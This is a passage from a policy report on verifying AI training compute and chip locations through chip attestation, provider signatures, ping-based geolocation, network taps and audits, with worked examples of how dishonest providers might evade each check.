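The running count makes this useful for measuring computing power. The difference between the counts from two challenges covers everything the chip did in between. The counter must be monotonic, meaning it can only go up, even when someone restarts the machine. If a chip missed a week of challenges, its next reply would then include that week's work in the count.

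In the earlier example, 29,000 H100s run at 40 per cent of their peak speed. Each chip's count would rise by about 3.5 × 10^19 operations a day, and the total by about 10^24. A regulator that collected one reply per chip per day would have 2.9 million replies by day 100, when the run reached 10^26 operations. That is a small amount of data for a modern server to check.

As with any signed report, the provider could delay or block these messages but not alter or replay them. Encryption would stop it from reading the count. But it could keep a chip off the regulator's network permanently, so that no later reply would reveal the missing work.

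A chip's failure to report must therefore have consequences, or a provider could escape the scheme by cutting the connection. One option is a legal presumption that a chip was running at full speed whenever it failed to report. An H100 at its peak of 10^15 operations a second would perform 2.6 × 10^21 in 30 days. If all 29,000 chips stopped reporting for that long, the regulator would attribute 7.5 × 10^25 operations to the cluster, three-quarters of the reporting threshold. An honest provider would then have a good reason to repair the connection quickly. The rule would need some tolerance, because large clusters always have faulty machines. If 1 per cent of the chips were out of service at any time, 290 would miss their reporting deadline on an ordinary day.

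The consequence of not reporting could also be built into the chip. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips might have to install a firmware update regularly, such as every three months, or stop working. O'Gara and colleagues describe offline licensing, in which a chip performs operations only while it holds a valid licence. A regulator could refuse to renew the licence of a chip that had stopped reporting, and the chip would stop working even if nobody knew where it was. Unlike a legal presumption, however, this approach could halt honest customers' work if the regulator's licensing system failed.

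### What existing chips can and cannot do

Chips already on sale support about half of this sequence. *Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne, Fist and Withers, 2024) argued that many of the features needed to govern AI through hardware were already common in commercial chips, but needed hardening against determined attackers. The largest missing piece for direct reporting is the count of operations.

| Function | On an H100 today | What direct reporting would add |
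|---|---|---|
| Proof of identity | Fused key and certificate chain | A registry of chips and owners |
| Signed answer to a nonce | Yes | A way to reach the chip without the customer's or provider's help |
| Encryption to the regulator | Only through software on the host | New firmware or a separate security processor |
| Count of operations | Performance counters, but no count in NVIDIA's list of attestation claims | A protected meter and a counter that survives restarts |
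| Which chips work together | Optional list of NVSwitch connections | Authenticated links between chips |
| Approximate location | Possible with the existing key | Landmark servers and probably new firmware |
| Penalty for silence | None | A licensing mechanism in the chip |

New firmware might be enough to add a count to the signed report, but making the count trustworthy would be harder when the customer controls the software and the provider controls the power supply. O'Gara and colleagues list secure meters, monotonic counters, protected memory, real-time clocks and secure power sources among the components that hardware mechanisms may need, and some of these would have to be part of the original design.

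Petrie and colleagues would put all the missing functions in a "guarantee processor", a second chip between the AI chip and the outside world, with both chips in the same tamper-proof enclosure. It could read all data and instructions entering or leaving the AI chip, and encrypt its reports for a chosen recipient, such as the owner or a regulator. Guarantee processors on different machines could also combine their results. A regulator could learn, for example, that a model had used fewer than 10^26 operations without seeing the exact total or anything else about the job.

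This would solve the problem of a customer who splits a run among four accounts, because the processors could show that all 29,000 chips had worked together. It is still a proposal. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early versions to be less secure and to apply only simpler rules. Major changes to a chip's architecture typically take two to three years, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The enclosure would also have to be fitted at the factory, so the scheme would not cover chips already in data centres.

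### Finding a chip by timing its reply

The nearest working example of direct checking is a method for estimating a chip's location. Governments want this mainly to detect chips smuggled past export controls. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview with Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025.

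In a ping-based check, a "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a nonce and starts a clock. The chip signs the nonce with its own key and sends it back. Signals can't travel faster than light, so the reply time limits how far away the chip can be:

d ≤ v × t / 2

Here d is the distance, v the speed of the signal and t the time between the request and the reply. Dividing by two accounts for the round trip. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so if a server in Singapore receives a valid reply after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Hainan, China's southernmost province, is roughly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip can't be there. Using the speed of light in a vacuum as a precaution would raise the limit to 1,500 kilometres, which still rules out Hainan.

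Estimating a chip's location from its reply time suits a network that the regulator doesn't control. A provider can delay a reply but can't make it arrive sooner than physics allows, so interference can only make a chip look further away than it is. Making a distant chip look near would require another device close to the landmark that could sign with the same key, which would probably take physical tampering.

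The time a chip takes to sign also counts. A chip that took 20 milliseconds would add 2,000 kilometres to the limit, enough to make the Singapore check useless. The verifier could subtract a known signing time, but only if it was sure no one could make the chip sign faster.

IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* judges checks of this kind the most promising option. They are harder to fool than GPS, though much less precise. GPS signals are also too weak to get through data centre walls, as Transformer notes. IAPS considers a version of these checks that needs only new software feasible and fairly cheap.

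Transformer also reports a successful demonstration on H100s. It used the chips' existing ability to prove their identity, and its landmark servers ran on Google Cloud Run, a commercial hosting service. This is good evidence that the basic exchange needs neither a new chip nor a purpose-built network of servers, but weaker evidence that the method would withstand an owner trying to defeat it. Rented landmarks are also a problem when the regulator wants to check a cloud provider's chips, because a regulator that used Google's servers to locate Google's chips would be relying on Google for the position of the landmark.

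In a 2026 CSET review, Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared ping-based checks with the alternatives. They covered five types of method: in-person inspections, mail inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools, and geolocation, which includes pings, GPS and inference from the networks a chip connects to. They asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only pings and in-person inspections met all four criteria. The others all fell short on security, and some also fell short on accuracy or verifiability.

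The CSET researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare inspections with pings. Inspections didn't find more diverted chips per dollar in any of them. The simulations rely on assumptions about how smugglers behave, but a result that holds across so many scenarios probably doesn't depend on any single assumption. CSET would still keep inspections as a supplement, especially to follow up on suspicious results.

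*NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026) reports CSET's estimate that pings are accurate to about 20 miles at best, which corresponds to an error of about a third of a millisecond in the reply time. That is precise enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not one data centre from its neighbour. A regulator could therefore confirm that 29,000 chips were in roughly the right area, but not that they were in the same building or working on the same job.

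### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring some form of location check for exported chips. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster were among the sponsors of the House version. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan called for exploring location verification. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised text in March 2026, and in July lawmakers moved to add the bill and two other China measures to the annual defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

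On 3 December 2026, Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, approved adding the three measures, which gave the plan the last supporter it needed. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The act seems likely to pass, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but it was not yet law as of 5 December.

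The act would not necessarily require pings. The March text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), defines a "chip security mechanism" broadly enough to include software, firmware, hardware and physical measures. Periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site would qualify. Pings are one of about four options, and the Commerce Department would choose among them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) also lists statements from companies as an option. A company's statement that its chips are where they should be amounts to reporting through the provider, so the act could become law without bringing direct reporting any closer.

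Even ping results might not go straight to the government. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group that supports the act, says companies would receive the location data and notify the authorities only if they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering. A signed reply would prove the chip's identity directly, but the government would still depend on a company to pass on the result.

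The March text would require Commerce to write a rule mandating a report if, after reasonable time for repairs, a mechanism still could not confirm that a chip had not gone to a forbidden destination. A chip that stopped responding would therefore eventually have to be reported. Another clause would allow but not require Commerce to keep a registry of the location and end user of every exported advanced chip. IAPS thinks a registry would make location checks more effective, and Rehman argues that it should be mandatory.

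Commerce would have a year after the act passed to require the first mechanisms, compared with 180 days in the original bill. It would have two years after passage to assess stronger ones, and could require them up to two years after finishing that assessment. Any requirement for new hardware might therefore come four years after passage, although Commerce could move faster.

Industry has questioned whether even the basic checks are feasible. In 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents NVIDIA among others, joined a letter that called for a full feasibility review before Congress legislated. In March 2026 the association described the bill's tracking requirements as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

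Representative Foster, an Illinois Democrat, says NVIDIA's own staff told him something different. In a November 2026 interview with MIT Technology Review, summarised by Newsroom America, he recalled their reaction in technical discussions as "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to the magazine's request to confirm it. Foster supports the bill, so he has an interest in showing that it would work, but his account is consistent with the H100 demonstration and with what NVIDIA did later that month.

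Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, and verification of that licence before the chip could connect. This is much closer to the licensing mechanism that O'Gara and colleagues describe, and it would build the penalty for not reporting into the chip.

### NVIDIA's own monitoring software

NVIDIA already sells chips that report on themselves to an outside service. In December 2025 it announced the software that collects these reports, now called Fleet Intelligence, and described it as "opt-in". The software became generally available as a free service in May 2026, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026). Customers use it to locate their GPUs, monitor faults and check cryptographically that nobody has tampered with the machines. It estimates location from server telemetry and communication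 delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

Fleet Intelligence will soon stop being optional for some customers. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced an expansion of its export compliance programmes that will require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use it. Three days later, chief executive Jensen Huang acknowledged to the Senate Banking Committee that smugglers were taking computers with NVIDIA chips into China.

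*Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs. That is only about a quarter of the estimated number smuggled into China in two years. NVIDIA hasn't given a start date for the new requirement or explained what will happen to companies that refuse. According to Voltgrid News, the software supports attestation only on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. H100s can also sign evidence, but the service apparently doesn't use that evidence.

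Customers can use the results to show the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls, where their chips are. The bureau sees the data during audits, and NVIDIA hasn't indicated whether it will share more. Fleet Intelligence is a technical step towards direct reporting, because it shows that a manufacturer can collect reports from more than 100,000 chips in many companies' data centres, over three times as many as the 29,000-chip run would need. But NVIDIA runs the service, so a regulator that relied on it would have to trust the chip maker instead of the cloud provider. That is awkward for an export regulator, because the chip maker earns money from the sales under investigation.

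### The missing customer

A chip's report doesn't identify who is using the chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which might be serving an American company's customers in the region or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The GPU's location and firmware could be the same in both cases.

US export rules now depend on this distinction. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires overseas data centres to have a licence if they supply more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) describes the rule and relays a report in The Information that NVIDIA now requires neoclouds to list their customers and each customer's needs before it allocates any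 chips. If the report is right, the company with the best technical view of the chips still has to ask cloud providers who is using them.

Supporters of the direct route reply that a regulator may not need the customer's name at first. If authenticated links between chips could prove that 29,000 of them had worked on one job and performed 10^26 operations, the regulator would know that a reportable run had taken place, however many accounts the customer had opened. It could then check the reports it had received from developers and demand the customer's name only if a report was missing. This argument is strong for rules on the size of training runs, but it doesn't help with a rule about Chinese customers, where the customer's identity decides whether the use is legal.

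The other reply is to include the customer's identity in the chip's report. Under a licensing scheme like those of O'Gara and Petrie, a customer could need its own licence for any job above a certain size, and the chip could include the licence number in its signed report. The regulator would issue the licences, so it would know who held them without asking the provider. But a shell company could apply for a licence as easily as it could open a cloud account, and the regulator would then have to investigate who owned it without the provider's billing records and knowledge of the customer.

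Both replies also rely on features that existing chips lack. For now, a regulator that wants the customer's name has to get it from the provider.

### Chips designed by the provider

Direct reporting also assumes that the provider doesn't control the root of trust. But Google, Amazon and Microsoft design their own AI chips (TPUs, Trainium and Maia, respectively). For such a chip, the provider can control the certificates, the firmware and the known-good values that a verifier checks the firmware against. These three companies dominate the market for rented computing infrastructure, so a regulator couldn't treat their chips as a minor exception.

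A dishonest provider in this position wouldn't have to break any cryptography. It could write firmware that counted only half of the operations and publish that firmware's fingerprint as the approved value. Every signature and measurement would then pass the regulator's checks. It could also make some chips without certificates and never enrol them. The evidence would still travel directly from the chip to the regulator, but it would be no more reliable than the provider's own account.

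Petrie and colleagues offer a partial answer, which is to make the guarantee processor a standard open-source design that anyone could audit and have all the parties that rely on it monitor its supply chain. If Google, Amazon and Microsoft had to fit the same independent processor to their own chips, the signature would no longer come from the company that made the chip. But the processor would have to be able to count the operations on each company's chip, and O'Gara and colleagues list the variety of chip designs and network layouts among the open problems.

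Records from outside the provider could help the regulator find unregistered chips. O'Gara and colleagues point out that a few firms dominate the supply chain and that TSMC in Taiwan is the leading manufacturer. If a provider outsources its chip manufacturing, the regulator could compare the manufacturer's delivery records with the number of chips enrolled. A large discrepancy would reveal hidden chips without any help from the provider. The comparison would not detect firmware that undercounted, so the regulator would also need to examine the source code and confirm that the approved fingerprint came from it.

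## The case for requiring both the chip's and the provider's signature

Direct reporting works only if nobody can get at the key inside the chip, but whoever owns a server can open its case. The evidence looks the same whether the server is in a guarded data centre or in a basement where its owner can tamper with it, and timing the chip's replies is too imprecise to tell the two apart.

Under the combined approach, both the chip and the cloud provider sign for the machine, so a false report would need two false signatures. Ideally, these would come from companies with no reason to help each other.

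### The physical-access gap

Intel's and AMD's processors encrypt memory to protect it from hostile software and from thieves who read memory chips offline. But both companies explicitly say they don't protect against active tampering with a running server. In 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access and inexpensive equipment could defeat the processors' security guarantees. The forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* says that updates to the processor's internal code can't fix the weakness, so it will last as long as the hardware does.

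Flashbots argues that the gap hardly matters to a company that rents machines from Google, because the company has a contract, knows whose servers it is using, and can sue. The gap does matter to outsiders who see only the evidence. A regulator is an outsider too, although it can demand records and impose fines. If a developer kept 29,000 chips in its own building and could tamper with them, the regulator could put little trust in a signed report of approved firmware and a modest operation count.

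An owner could also combine evidence from two machines. The work runs on a server under the owner's physical control, while a second server in a real data centre answers queries about location. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) calls this a proxy attack. Both sets of signatures are valid, but they describe different computers. Any scheme that requires two signatures therefore has to prove that both came from the same machine.

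### How Data Center Execution Assurance works

Rezabek and colleagues, most of whom work at Flashbots, designed a protocol for this called Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA). It links the processor's evidence, which traces back to Intel, to evidence from the server's TPM, which traces back to the cloud provider. The protocol has four steps on a bare-metal server.

1. *Measured boot.* As the server starts, an Intel feature called Trusted Execution Technology takes fingerprints of the firmware, the hypervisor and the virtual TPM software. It stores them in registers of the server's physical TPM.
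2. *A sealed key.* The virtual TPM creates a signing key that works only while those registers hold approved values. The physical TPM signs a fingerprint of this key, and the provider's certificate vouches that the physical TPM belongs to a machine in its data centre.
3. *The link.* The customer's protected virtual machine puts a hash of the sealed key's public half into the evidence that the processor signs.
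4. *The check.* The verifier sends a nonce and receives both sets of evidence. It checks the two certificate chains, confirms that the hash matches the key that signed the TPM evidence, and compares the measurements.

The TPM's and the processor's records can be compared because they cover some of the same things, such as the virtual machine's firmware settings and operating system kernel. If the records differ, they probably came from different machines. But matching records don't prove that they came from the same machine, because two servers with identical software produce identical values. Rezabek and colleagues stress that the provider's certificate and the processor's unique identifier identify the machine.

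If an owner tries the proxy attack against this protocol, the hashes won't match, because the evidence from the server in the basement identifies one key and the TPM in the data centre signs with another. If the owner changes the software on the data-centre server to help with the deception, the boot measurements will change and the sealed key will stop working.

Each virtual machine also needs its own key. If a provider copies a virtual machine together with its key, the verifier can't tell the copies apart, which would be a problem for a regulator trying to count machines. Rezabek and colleagues suggest a public log of keys, where anyone could see a duplicate.

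The protocol is weaker on a managed virtual machine, where the provider runs the virtual TPM and certifies its key. Rezabek and colleagues acknowledge that the link then depends on the provider's conduct as well as on sealed hardware. The stronger version, on a bare-metal server, protects against a tenant who controls the host software. This helps a regulator who suspects the customer, but is much less useful to one who suspects the provider.

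### What the prototype established

Rezabek and colleagues built the bare-metal version on Google Cloud, using servers with Intel's TDX technology, and timed each component over 500 runs. Getting a signed statement took about 0.3 seconds from a virtual TPM and 0.55 seconds from a physical one. Getting the processor's evidence took about 0.05 seconds on a Google virtual machine and 1.1 seconds on a local server. Comparing the measurements took about 0.2 seconds. Their overall estimate of 0.6 seconds roughly matches the sum of the faster figures, while the slower ones add up to nearly two seconds.

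Either is fast enough for compute reporting. With eight H100s to a server, 29,000 chips occupy about 3,600 servers. At two seconds per server, a regulator could check them all one after another in two hours.

They also proved a security theorem in the Universal Composability framework, a standard method in cryptography. Such a proof shows that no observer could tell the real protocol from an ideal one, in this case a processor that always correctly reports whether it is in the cloud. The proof covers an attacker who controls all the host software and every communication channel.

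For a regulator, the theorem's assumptions matter more than its result. Rezabek and colleagues assume that nobody tampers with the hardware, that the provider certifies only genuine TPMs in its own data centres, and that the processor has no undiscovered flaws. They also exclude attacks that only stop evidence from arriving. A dishonest provider could break the first two assumptions and withhold evidence, so the theorem doesn't cover the party a regulator may worry about most. If the TPM link fails, though, the verifier still has the processor's ordinary evidence and is no worse off than it would be without the link.

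Few clouds have the necessary equipment. Rezabek and colleagues compared Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM and OVH, and found that only Google offered TDX on both managed and bare-metal machines with access to the right TPMs. AMD's current technology lacks the registers needed for the comparison. Arm has designed suitable registers, but no processor with them was on sale. The provider must also agree to certify its TPMs and let customers use them. Flashbots warns that some providers may refuse, because this adds work and could expose details of their systems.

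### Intel's ownership endorsements

Intel has a simpler scheme called Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE). The provider signs a short statement that a particular server belongs to it, and the verifier matches that statement to the server's evidence.

Each Intel server in the scheme has an identifier that its owner can reset, and the hardware includes this identifier in its evidence. Intel signs a separate manifest that links this identifier to the permanent identifiers of the server's processors. The provider keeps an inventory of its processors and signs an endorsement for each server. If the identifier in the evidence matches a valid endorsement, the verifier knows which company claims the machine.

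*A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), a working draft from July, defines the format. An endorsement contains the server's identifier, the owner's name (preferably a web domain) and the start and end dates of its validity. Intel has released open-source tools for creating and checking endorsements. The 29,000-chip cluster would need about 3,600 endorsements, which a provider could generate from its existing inventory.

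POE needs no sealed keys or special boot process, but it doesn't cover the host software. A modified hypervisor wouldn't invalidate an endorsement, and neither would a firmware update, because Intel keeps the identifier constant so that providers don't have to sign everything again. Rezabek and colleagues suggest using POE to establish who owns the hardware and DCEA to check whether the software beneath the virtual machine is in an approved state.

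An endorsement can also remain valid after it stops being true. Intel's tool makes each one valid for five years unless the provider chooses a shorter period, and the format has no built-in way to revoke a single endorsement. When a provider sells a server, it is supposed to reset the server's identifier, which makes the old endorsement useless. Flashbots points out that a colluding operator could skip the reset and move the server elsewhere, where it would keep producing valid evidence of being in the cloud. A regulator could reduce this risk by requiring endorsements to expire after, say, 30 days, but a provider willing to lie could renew them.

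### Google's host registry

Google already runs a service much like this. Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* explains how to check that an Intel-based virtual machine is running on one of the company's servers. The processor's certificate contains an identifier that anyone can look up in a public registry. The entry gives the server's zone and the date Google last renewed its attestation certificates.

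The service also ties the evidence to a customer account. When Google starts a virtual machine, it puts a hash of the customer's project number, the zone and the machine's ID into a register that the processor's signature covers. This lets the customer confirm that the evidence comes from its own machine.

This could partly solve the problem of the missing customer. Suppose a regulator requires Google to declare which project used each machine. The regulator can hash the declared details and compare the result with the value in the processor's evidence. If Google declared one project when the machine started and another three months later, the hashes wouldn't match. The processor hasn't checked who the customer is, because Google supplied the value. But Google can't change its account of a machine afterwards undetected, provided the regulator collected the evidence at the time.

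A full reporting scheme would need the provider to sign a list of chips, customers and dates. The regulator's verifier would compare this list with the chips' reports. If the provider attributed 20,000 chips to a customer but reports from 29,000 chips carried that customer's project number, the regulator would ask about the other 9,000. The regulator would still need the provider's billing records to learn who was behind the project number.

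Flashbots has added Google's check to its verification software because the check is available now, but it would prefer POE, which any hosting company could adopt. Other providers differ in what they sign. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, Microsoft's certificate for a virtual TPM shows that the machine is in Azure, while OVH provides no such statement. Amazon's Nitro system puts everything into one document signed by Amazon. This document is the easiest to check, but a regulator that wanted two independent signatures would get only one.

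### Extending the scheme to AI chips

DCEA, POE and Google's registry cover server processors, but a regulator wants to know about the AI chips attached to them. The best starting point is software that already collects evidence from both. Gloria Z describes an example from Tinfoil, a company that sells private access to AI models. When one of Tinfoil's protected virtual machines starts, a small program requests evidence from the attached GPUs and adds the outcome to the report that the server's processor signs. If that report also carried the provider's endorsement, it would indirectly tie the GPUs to a named data centre.

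The provider could also endorse each GPU directly. Flashbots notes that nothing in POE's design is specific to Intel, so NVIDIA or AMD could adopt it. But GPUs would need a different way to cancel old endorsements. An H100's identity key is permanent, so a provider that sold the chip couldn't reset it to make the old endorsement useless. Somebody would have to keep a list of cancelled endorsements, and verifiers would have to check it.

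Even then, the regulator would have evidence about thousands of separate servers, and would still need the authenticated links and protected operation counts that direct reporting requires. Customers would also have to run their training jobs inside protected virtual machines. A bare-metal tenant who didn't would produce none of this evidence, so the law would have to make using protected virtual machines a condition of renting at that scale.

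### When the provider has something to gain

Rezabek and colleagues treat the data centre as a "disinterested, mutually trusted third party". They reason that a provider that tampered with a customer's server would lose far more in reputation and future sales than it could gain.

This is plausible in the situations they have in mind. Suppose a genomics company processes its customers' DNA on Google Cloud, and a customer wants proof that the data is there. The customer worries that the genomics company might run the software on its own hardware and look at the data. Google has little use for the data and a large business to protect. An attack inside one of its data centres would also need several people to get past guards and cameras, and any of them might talk. Dionna Glaze, a former Google engineer quoted in *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, made the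 same point about ordering staff to steal from customers: "one whistleblower destroys your multi-billion dollar business".

When a regulator is checking the provider itself, the provider has the conflict of interest that Heim and colleagues acknowledge. Its reputation with customers is also a weaker safeguard, because customers leave a provider that steals from them but benefit from one that hides their training runs from the government. The deterrent has to be fines, criminal penalties or public anger, which follow only if somebody finds out.

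The value of a second signature depends on whether the two can fail together:

P(false report accepted) = P(provider lies) × P(chip evidence is also false, given that the provider lies)

Suppose, using invented figures, that 5 per cent of providers would sign a false report and that the chip's evidence would be false in 2 per cent of cases. If the two were independent, the regulator would accept a false report 0.1 per cent of the time. But the provider has physical access to the chips, and if a provider prepared to lie could also falsify their evidence half the time, the rate would rise to 2.5 per cent. In this example, most of the benefit of requiring both signatures disappears because one company controls both the machine and the second signature, and that control is greatest when the provider also designs the chips.

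Requiring both signatures also produces more false alarms. If, for innocent reasons, 1 per cent of the chip reports and 1 per cent of the provider's records were missing on a given day, nearly 600 of the 29,000 chips would fail the combined check, compared with 290 if only one signature were required.

The provider's signature is still useful when the provider's honesty is in doubt. Flashbots describes the cloud provider in these schemes as a named, accountable participant instead of an invisible assumption. A signed false statement is evidence in a prosecution, and it commits the provider to one version of events that inspectors can later test.

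Requiring both signatures works best against a customer who is deceiving an independent provider, such as a shell company that rents bare-metal servers and tampers with their software. It is weakest when the provider and the developer are the same firm.

### Monitors on the network cables

Some researchers would treat both signatures as unproven claims and collect evidence that neither company controls. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, describes this approach in the most detail. It is meant for an arms-control agreement between rival states, where the inspected party could be a government working with all its AI companies.

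The main instrument is a network tap. An optical splitter on the cables connecting a group of AI servers to the outside world sends the tap a copy of all traffic. The tap hashes each batch of packets without interpreting the data and sends only the hashes to the inspecting side. The operator keeps the data itself, or enough information to reproduce it.

A hash used this way is called a commitment. The inspectors can't read the traffic from it, but they can tell if the operator later substitutes different traffic, because the hash will no longer match. Weeks or months later, the inspectors pick some hashes at random, and the operator must feed the matching data into a sealed group of computers in its own data centre. These computers check the hashes, rerun the AI work, compare the results with the record, and release only a minimal verdict.

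Random selection keeps the cost down. If a fraction f of the records is false and the inspectors check n of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is:

P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false record, inspectors need to check 300 records if 1 per cent are false, or about 3,000 if 0.1 per cent are false. The draft assumes that a cheating state wants to stay hidden, so inspectors need to catch it only once. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of detection multiplied by what the state would lose if caught exceeds the expected gain.

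Neither side has to trust the other's electronics. The sealed group includes computers from each side and from a third party, and all of them must agree before a verdict leaves the building. The operator receives a copy of everything the tap sends and recomputes the hashes to check that the tap isn't leaking secrets. Both sides need to inspect only simple parts such as the splitters, which are essentially strands of glass fused together.

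The draft sets several practical requirements for the monitoring equipment. It must fit existing AI hardware, since new chips take years to develop. It should cost less than 10 per cent of the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1 per cent. It should use parts that companies already make and take weeks or months to install. Checks should be mostly automatic, and inspectors should be able to change what they look for without replacing equipment. Compromising a single supply chain should not be enough to compromise the result. Guards, cameras and sensors must protect the equipment for as long as it operates, because nobody has a dependable way to detect every kind of tampering afterwards.

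These monitors work better for the everyday use of AI models than for training, which is a problem for compute reporting. A group of a few hundred chips can answer users' questions with little outside traffic, so a tap on its external connection captures most of the relevant traffic. In a training run on 29,000 chips, the important traffic flows between the chips. Inspectors would have to either treat the whole cluster as one group, which hides that traffic, or tap the much faster internal network. According to the draft, tapping the internal network would probably require random sampling of the optical signal, and engineers are still testing whether splitters work at those speeds.

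The draft also calls for a device of a simple, fixed form to strip hidden messages from network traffic, but nobody has built one. The cost estimate depends on how much unrelated data enters and leaves an AI data centre, which outsiders don't know. Rerunning the work exactly requires a record of the hardware, software and batch sizes, and the draft's demonstration used a model with only 4 billion parameters. A mismatch could mean cheating, a software bug or a faulty memory chip, and the two sides would need to agree in advance on how to tell which.

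Gloria Z describes a related design in which all encrypted traffic passes through a gateway and an auditor picks packets at random. For each packet picked, the operator shows that it was part of an earlier commitment and reruns the work inside a trusted execution environment. This design is simpler, but it again relies on the chip maker. Researchers have tried it only with a small model on a server processor.

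A national regulator probably doesn't need the full arms-control version, because it can prosecute a company that breaks a seal and may be willing to trust a chip maker in its own country. A few taps under the regulator's control, with hashes stored where the provider can't reach them, would still give it a record to compare with both signatures.

### Accredited auditors

A regulator could also send people to look at the machines. After the 2025 attacks, several blockchain projects formed an alliance, also named Proof of Cloud, in which human witnesses confirm that a particular provider controls a particular server. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, only this basic level was operating when the post appeared, and the alliance had not yet opened its register to public queries. Two planned levels would add TPM checks, like those in DCEA, and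 continuous monitoring.

The post objects that checking every processor in person doesn't scale. This is a serious problem for an open network with servers all over the world, but less so for a regulator inspecting a handful of very large clusters. The 3,600 servers in the example contain about 7,200 processors if each has two. An inspector who spent 15 minutes on each processor would need about 1,800 hours, or roughly one working year. Checking a random sample of 300 would take less than two weeks of full-time work and would have about a 95 per cent chance of revealing a problem that affected 1 per cent of all the processors.

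An auditor could sign its findings in a form that software can check. Bronk and colleagues allow an organisation other than the named owner to sign an ownership endorsement. They intended this for companies that set up servers on an owner's behalf, but an accredited auditor or a government agency could use the same format, so that the provider would no longer be vouching for itself. Rezabek and colleagues likewise suggest that a trusted authority could certify machines outside the cloud if their enclosures were tamper-evident and recorded intrusions. This could extend the scheme to developers with their own data centres.

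Bronk and colleagues also warn that an endorsement is only as trustworthy as its signer, and that applies to auditors. A provider that chose and paid its own auditor would have some influence over the result, so the regulator should assign and rotate the auditors. An inspection shows only where a server was on one day. To learn whether it stayed there, the regulator would need seals, cameras or surprise visits.

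### Auditing the hardware

An inspector can confirm that a server is in the right rack with its seals unbroken, but can't see whether the chips inside do what their maker says. Every scheme that uses chip evidence depends on the chips doing so, and Gloria Z considers the difficulty of verifying this the biggest problem in using trusted execution environments for AI governance. Outsiders have little access to the design, manufacture and supply chain of a modern processor. An auditor might be allowed into the factory, but everyone else would then have to trust the auditor.

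The keys are even harder to audit than the circuits. Anyone who held a chip's key, or could certify a new key as the manufacturer does, could in principle produce valid evidence without having the chip. Gloria Z suggests requiring keys from several organisations, which would spread the trust among them but still require it. A longer-term possibility is the physically unclonable function, a circuit that derives its key from tiny manufacturing variations, so nobody has to create and install the key.

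*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* is more pessimistic. The draft cites research in which a malicious change to a chip added no components and left the layout intact, so even an electron microscope would be unlikely to reveal it. Nuclear inspectors have tried for three decades to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple circuits. The draft also quotes a review's conclusion that there is "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system". It therefore advises researchers to give low priority to building AI chips that both sides could trust, and to focus on cross-checks between simple devices.

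Gloria Z thinks open hardware designs could gradually solve much of the problem, as open-source software did for encryption. Projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra publish designs for security chips, and some are in commercial products, including Chromebooks. Outsiders can study these designs, but they can't easily confirm that the factory followed them.

The two positions are closer than they look, because the open designs are for small components that store keys and check firmware. These components are far simpler than an H100 and nearer in complexity to a network tap or the guarantee processor that Petrie and colleagues propose. A regulator could plausibly ask for an auditable monitor beside the AI chip well before anyone can audit the chip itself.

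## What a dishonest provider could still hide

Even if a chip reported accurately and had an auditable monitor beside it, its report would cover only that chip. A dishonest provider could pass on the report unaltered and lie about which customer had used the chip. The provider could also own other chips that the regulator did not know about.

An illustrative case shows which of these lies each route would detect. A provider has 100,000 registered H100s and rents 40,000 of them to one developer for 90 days (7,776,000 seconds). Each chip has a peak speed of 989 teraFLOP/s, or 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second. The training job achieves 34 per cent of that, the utilisation that Heim and colleagues assumed. The total is:

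C = 40,000 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.34 × 7,776,000 ≈ 1.05 × 10^26 operations

This is just above 10^26, the threshold in the repealed Executive Order 14110. Suppose a current rule uses the same threshold and the provider wants to hide the run from the regulator.

### Misreporting

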